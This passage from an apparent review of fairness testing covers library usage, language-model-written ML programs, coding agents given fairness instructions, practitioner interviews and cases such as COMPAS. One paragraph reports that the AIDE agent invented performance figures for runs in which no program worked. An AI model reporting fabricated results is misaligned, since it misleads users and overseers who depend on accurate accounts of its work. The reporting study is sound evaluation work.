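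Of the 60 practical projects, 83% used what Das and colleagues call utility metrics, such as the number of false positives. About one in six used a library's ready-made comparison between groups. The others may have compared groups too, since a programmer can calculate the differences between groups from such counts. None of the 60 projects used the libraries' measures for individuals or for subgroups, such as older women.

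The researchers sorted 4,212 reports and comments from the libraries' discussion pages by topic to find out what goes wrong. A third were about datasets, 20% were opinions or requests for them, and 12% were about preparing features. Only about 1% were about troubleshooting, although the paper's abstract emphasises it. Users asked, for example, how to handle several protected attributes at once and how two fairness measures differ. Programmers seem to have at least as much trouble deciding what to measure as getting the software to run. However, the libraries' developers also took part in these discussions, which don't come from the 204 projects.

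Das and colleagues counted which functions programmers call, but didn't run the projects to measure their fairness gaps. Their search also excluded every program that uses no fairness library, so it can't show how many ML programs have no fairness checks.

### Programs written by language models

Many programmers now ask a language model to write their code. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026), Bui, Heilmann and colleagues asked ten language models to write programs for seven prediction tasks, including credit risk, reoffending and income. They listed the available columns in the prompt and told the model to use only the useful ones. These columns included protected attributes and three irrelevant columns, such as favourite colour.

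On average, the programs used a given protected attribute in about 88% of cases. The average fell to about 59% when the researchers asked for ordinary if-then rules instead of an ML program. The language models left out some columns. For example, Llama 3.3 70B included 89% of the protected attributes but only 11% of the irrelevant columns.

The wording of the request made a large difference. The table shows how often ML programs used protected attributes after different instructions.

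| Instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | CodeGemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about bias | 89% | 79% | 71% | 99% |
| Avoid biased code | 86% | 74% | 83% | 97% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 57% | 38% | 59% | 91% |
| Do not use race, sex, age and other named columns | 4% | 3% | 9% | 76% |

Bui and colleagues call the use of protected attributes a deliberate choice. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for useful columns, and race or sex can help predict an outcome. The study also counts age and region as sensitive when predicting insurance charges, although insurers often use them to set prices.

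The researchers read 180 of the programs that used protected attributes and found no technique for reducing unfairness in any of them. Half came from the basic prompt and half from a prompt with instructions not to use sensitive attributes and to think step by step, so raising the problem didn't lead the models to add such a technique either. But the researchers didn't request one in either prompt, and they generally limited answers to 512 tokens, roughly a page of code. Even the most detailed version of the task, which specified accuracy, F1 and several other measures, didn't include a comparison between groups. The finding is therefore better evidence of what language models leave out unless someone asks for it than of what they can do.

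A program can use a protected attribute without having a fairness bug. Bui and colleagues did not run the programs, so they could not measure SPD or EOD. Valentim and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing the attribute usually narrows the gap between groups, but there were exceptions in the tests on altered datasets.

A program that never reads the protected attribute has the opposite problem, because it can't compare groups. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) observed this in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, which studied programs written by agents that repeatedly run and revise their code. They gave two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, 17,000 skin photographs and asked for a program that detects malignant growths. They varied the instruction and ran each agent seven times with each version.

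| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the task only | Never reads skin tone | About half the programs use skin tone as an input |
| Add "be fair towards skin tone" | Never reads skin tone | Uses skin tone as an input, reweights by outcome instead of skin tone |
| Name the gap to minimise | 3 of 7 measure the gap and try to reduce it | 2 of 7 report results by skin tone |
| Also suggest methods | All 7 measure the gap and try to reduce it | 2 of 7 reweight by skin tone |

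None of these instructions reliably made the programs fairer. The researchers tested the programs on 656 other photographs, balanced between light and dark skin, and measured the gap in AUC between the groups with the best and worst results. Programs that gave more weight to rarer skin tones often ranked photographs of the darkest skin little better than chance. Extra weight can't make a model fair to a group if it has learned no useful pattern for that group.

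Three programs written by human experts did better on both accuracy and fairness. All three considered overall AUC and the gap together when choosing which version of the trained network to keep, whereas agents usually search for the best overall score. The fairest of the three also used training data with duplicate and mislabelled photographs removed, so its advantage may come partly from cleaner data.

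AIDE also invented performance figures for its summary in some runs where none of its programs ran successfully. A doctor who can't read the code would have no way to tell that the figures were invented. The researchers had to repair AIDE before they could test it properly.

Both agents used OpenAI models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, and most of the models Bui and colleagues tested are at least as old. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so today's programs may be more accurate and include more fairness checks. These figures are better evidence of the effect of vague instructions than of current failure rates.

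Research on ordinary code also suggests that a general request for fairness works less well than a specific requirement. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 343 programming tasks with a team of agents in different roles. Bias fell when the agents in early roles correctly defined what the code should take into account, but telling every agent to be fair made the results worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found that ChatGPT's functions were much less often biased by sex when it could choose which inputs to use than when it had to use them all. The language models that Bui and colleagues tested could also choose their inputs but still used most protected attributes, so the benefit may not extend to ML programs.

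### What developers say about their work

De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people at a South American software company in mid-2024. The interviewees worked on sign-language translation, models for the energy industry, language models for education, and face recognition. Data scientists ran most of the fairness tests and adjusted the models afterwards, while professional testers mainly suggested situations to test. The teams had no standard procedure for fairness testing.

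The measures the interviewees named were mostly accuracy, precision and recall, which reveal a gap between groups only when calculated separately for each group. Some teams did compare groups, for example by checking how a system responded to people with different skin tones. None of the interviewers' six questions was about hyperparameters, and the paper's list of testing strategies doesn't include them. It is therefore unclear whether anyone at the company compares groups when choosing a hyperparameter such as tree depth.

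Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Many at first confused fairness with accuracy. One, discussing a Covid-19 dataset, said that if accuracy is above 80%, "then the model is fair". Twelve practitioners defined fairness in terms of good data, ten in terms of how the model behaves and four in terms of ethics. Some gave more than one definition.

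In both interview studies, many participants saw balanced data as the main protection against unfairness. Some meant that each social group should be well represented, while others meant that each outcome should be equally common. One participant in the company study said that a good distribution of classes is critical to avoiding bias. In Valentim and colleagues' experiments, however, balancing by outcome was often the worst option for fairness. A team that balances outcomes and then checks only accuracy could make its model less fair while believing it has dealt with the problem. This is the clearest case in which a fault from the experiments seems likely to occur in ordinary work, although neither interview study measured the resulting models.

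A few participants worked more systematically. One team discussed fairness when planning each stage of work and reported results by gender, age and region. Another participant's team removed city and gender from a model and found it fairer without them. This is the kind of before-and-after comparison researchers make, but the paper gives no figures for it.

Participants in both studies described similar obstacles. They lacked time, data on smaller groups, and agreement on which measure to use. Model performance, deadlines and unfinished features often took priority over fairness. At the South American company, participants also mentioned a lack of suitable tools and of colleagues with the right experience. Several said they had not tested how their models would respond to large changes in the data, so they might not notice a fairness gap that appears when their users change.

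People who agree to an interview about fairness are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The company interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, and four projects at one firm can't represent the industry. But the finding that participants had difficulty choosing measures is better supported, because users raise the same difficulty on the fairness libraries' discussion pages.

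### Systems in use

The papers above cite three well-known cases of unfairness in systems that organisations built for real decisions. The best documented is COMPAS, the risk score behind the dataset of the same name. Das and colleagues recount that journalists compared the scores with later criminal records and found a gap in false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The journalists couldn't retrain the model with one step changed, so the gap could have come from the arrest data, the choice of what to predict, the algorithm, or the cut-off for "high risk".

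Boufaied and colleagues mention a recruitment tool at Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women, but they don't report the size of the gap or which step caused it. Bui and colleagues cite COMPAS and a Dutch welfare benefits system as failures of programs designed by people. They don't separate the effects of preprocessing, algorithm and hyperparameters from those of the data and the system's purpose either. They also use COMPAS to argue for leaving out protected attributes, but it is a poor example because COMPAS doesn't use race as an input and still showed a racial gap.

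These cases are therefore strong evidence that unfair systems reach the public, but not that a particular choice in an ML program made them unfair. An investigator would need the original data and code to identify the cause. The cases also can't show how common fairness bugs are, because investigators tend to pick systems they already suspect.

Even the organisation that runs a system may be unable to measure its EOD. In the loan example, the bank would see after a year that 89% of the approved men and 86% of the approved women had repaid, and might conclude that the model treats them almost equally. It would not know that it had refused 20% of the qualified men (20 people) and 40% of the qualified women (also 20 people). To find this out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects and accept that some of them will default.
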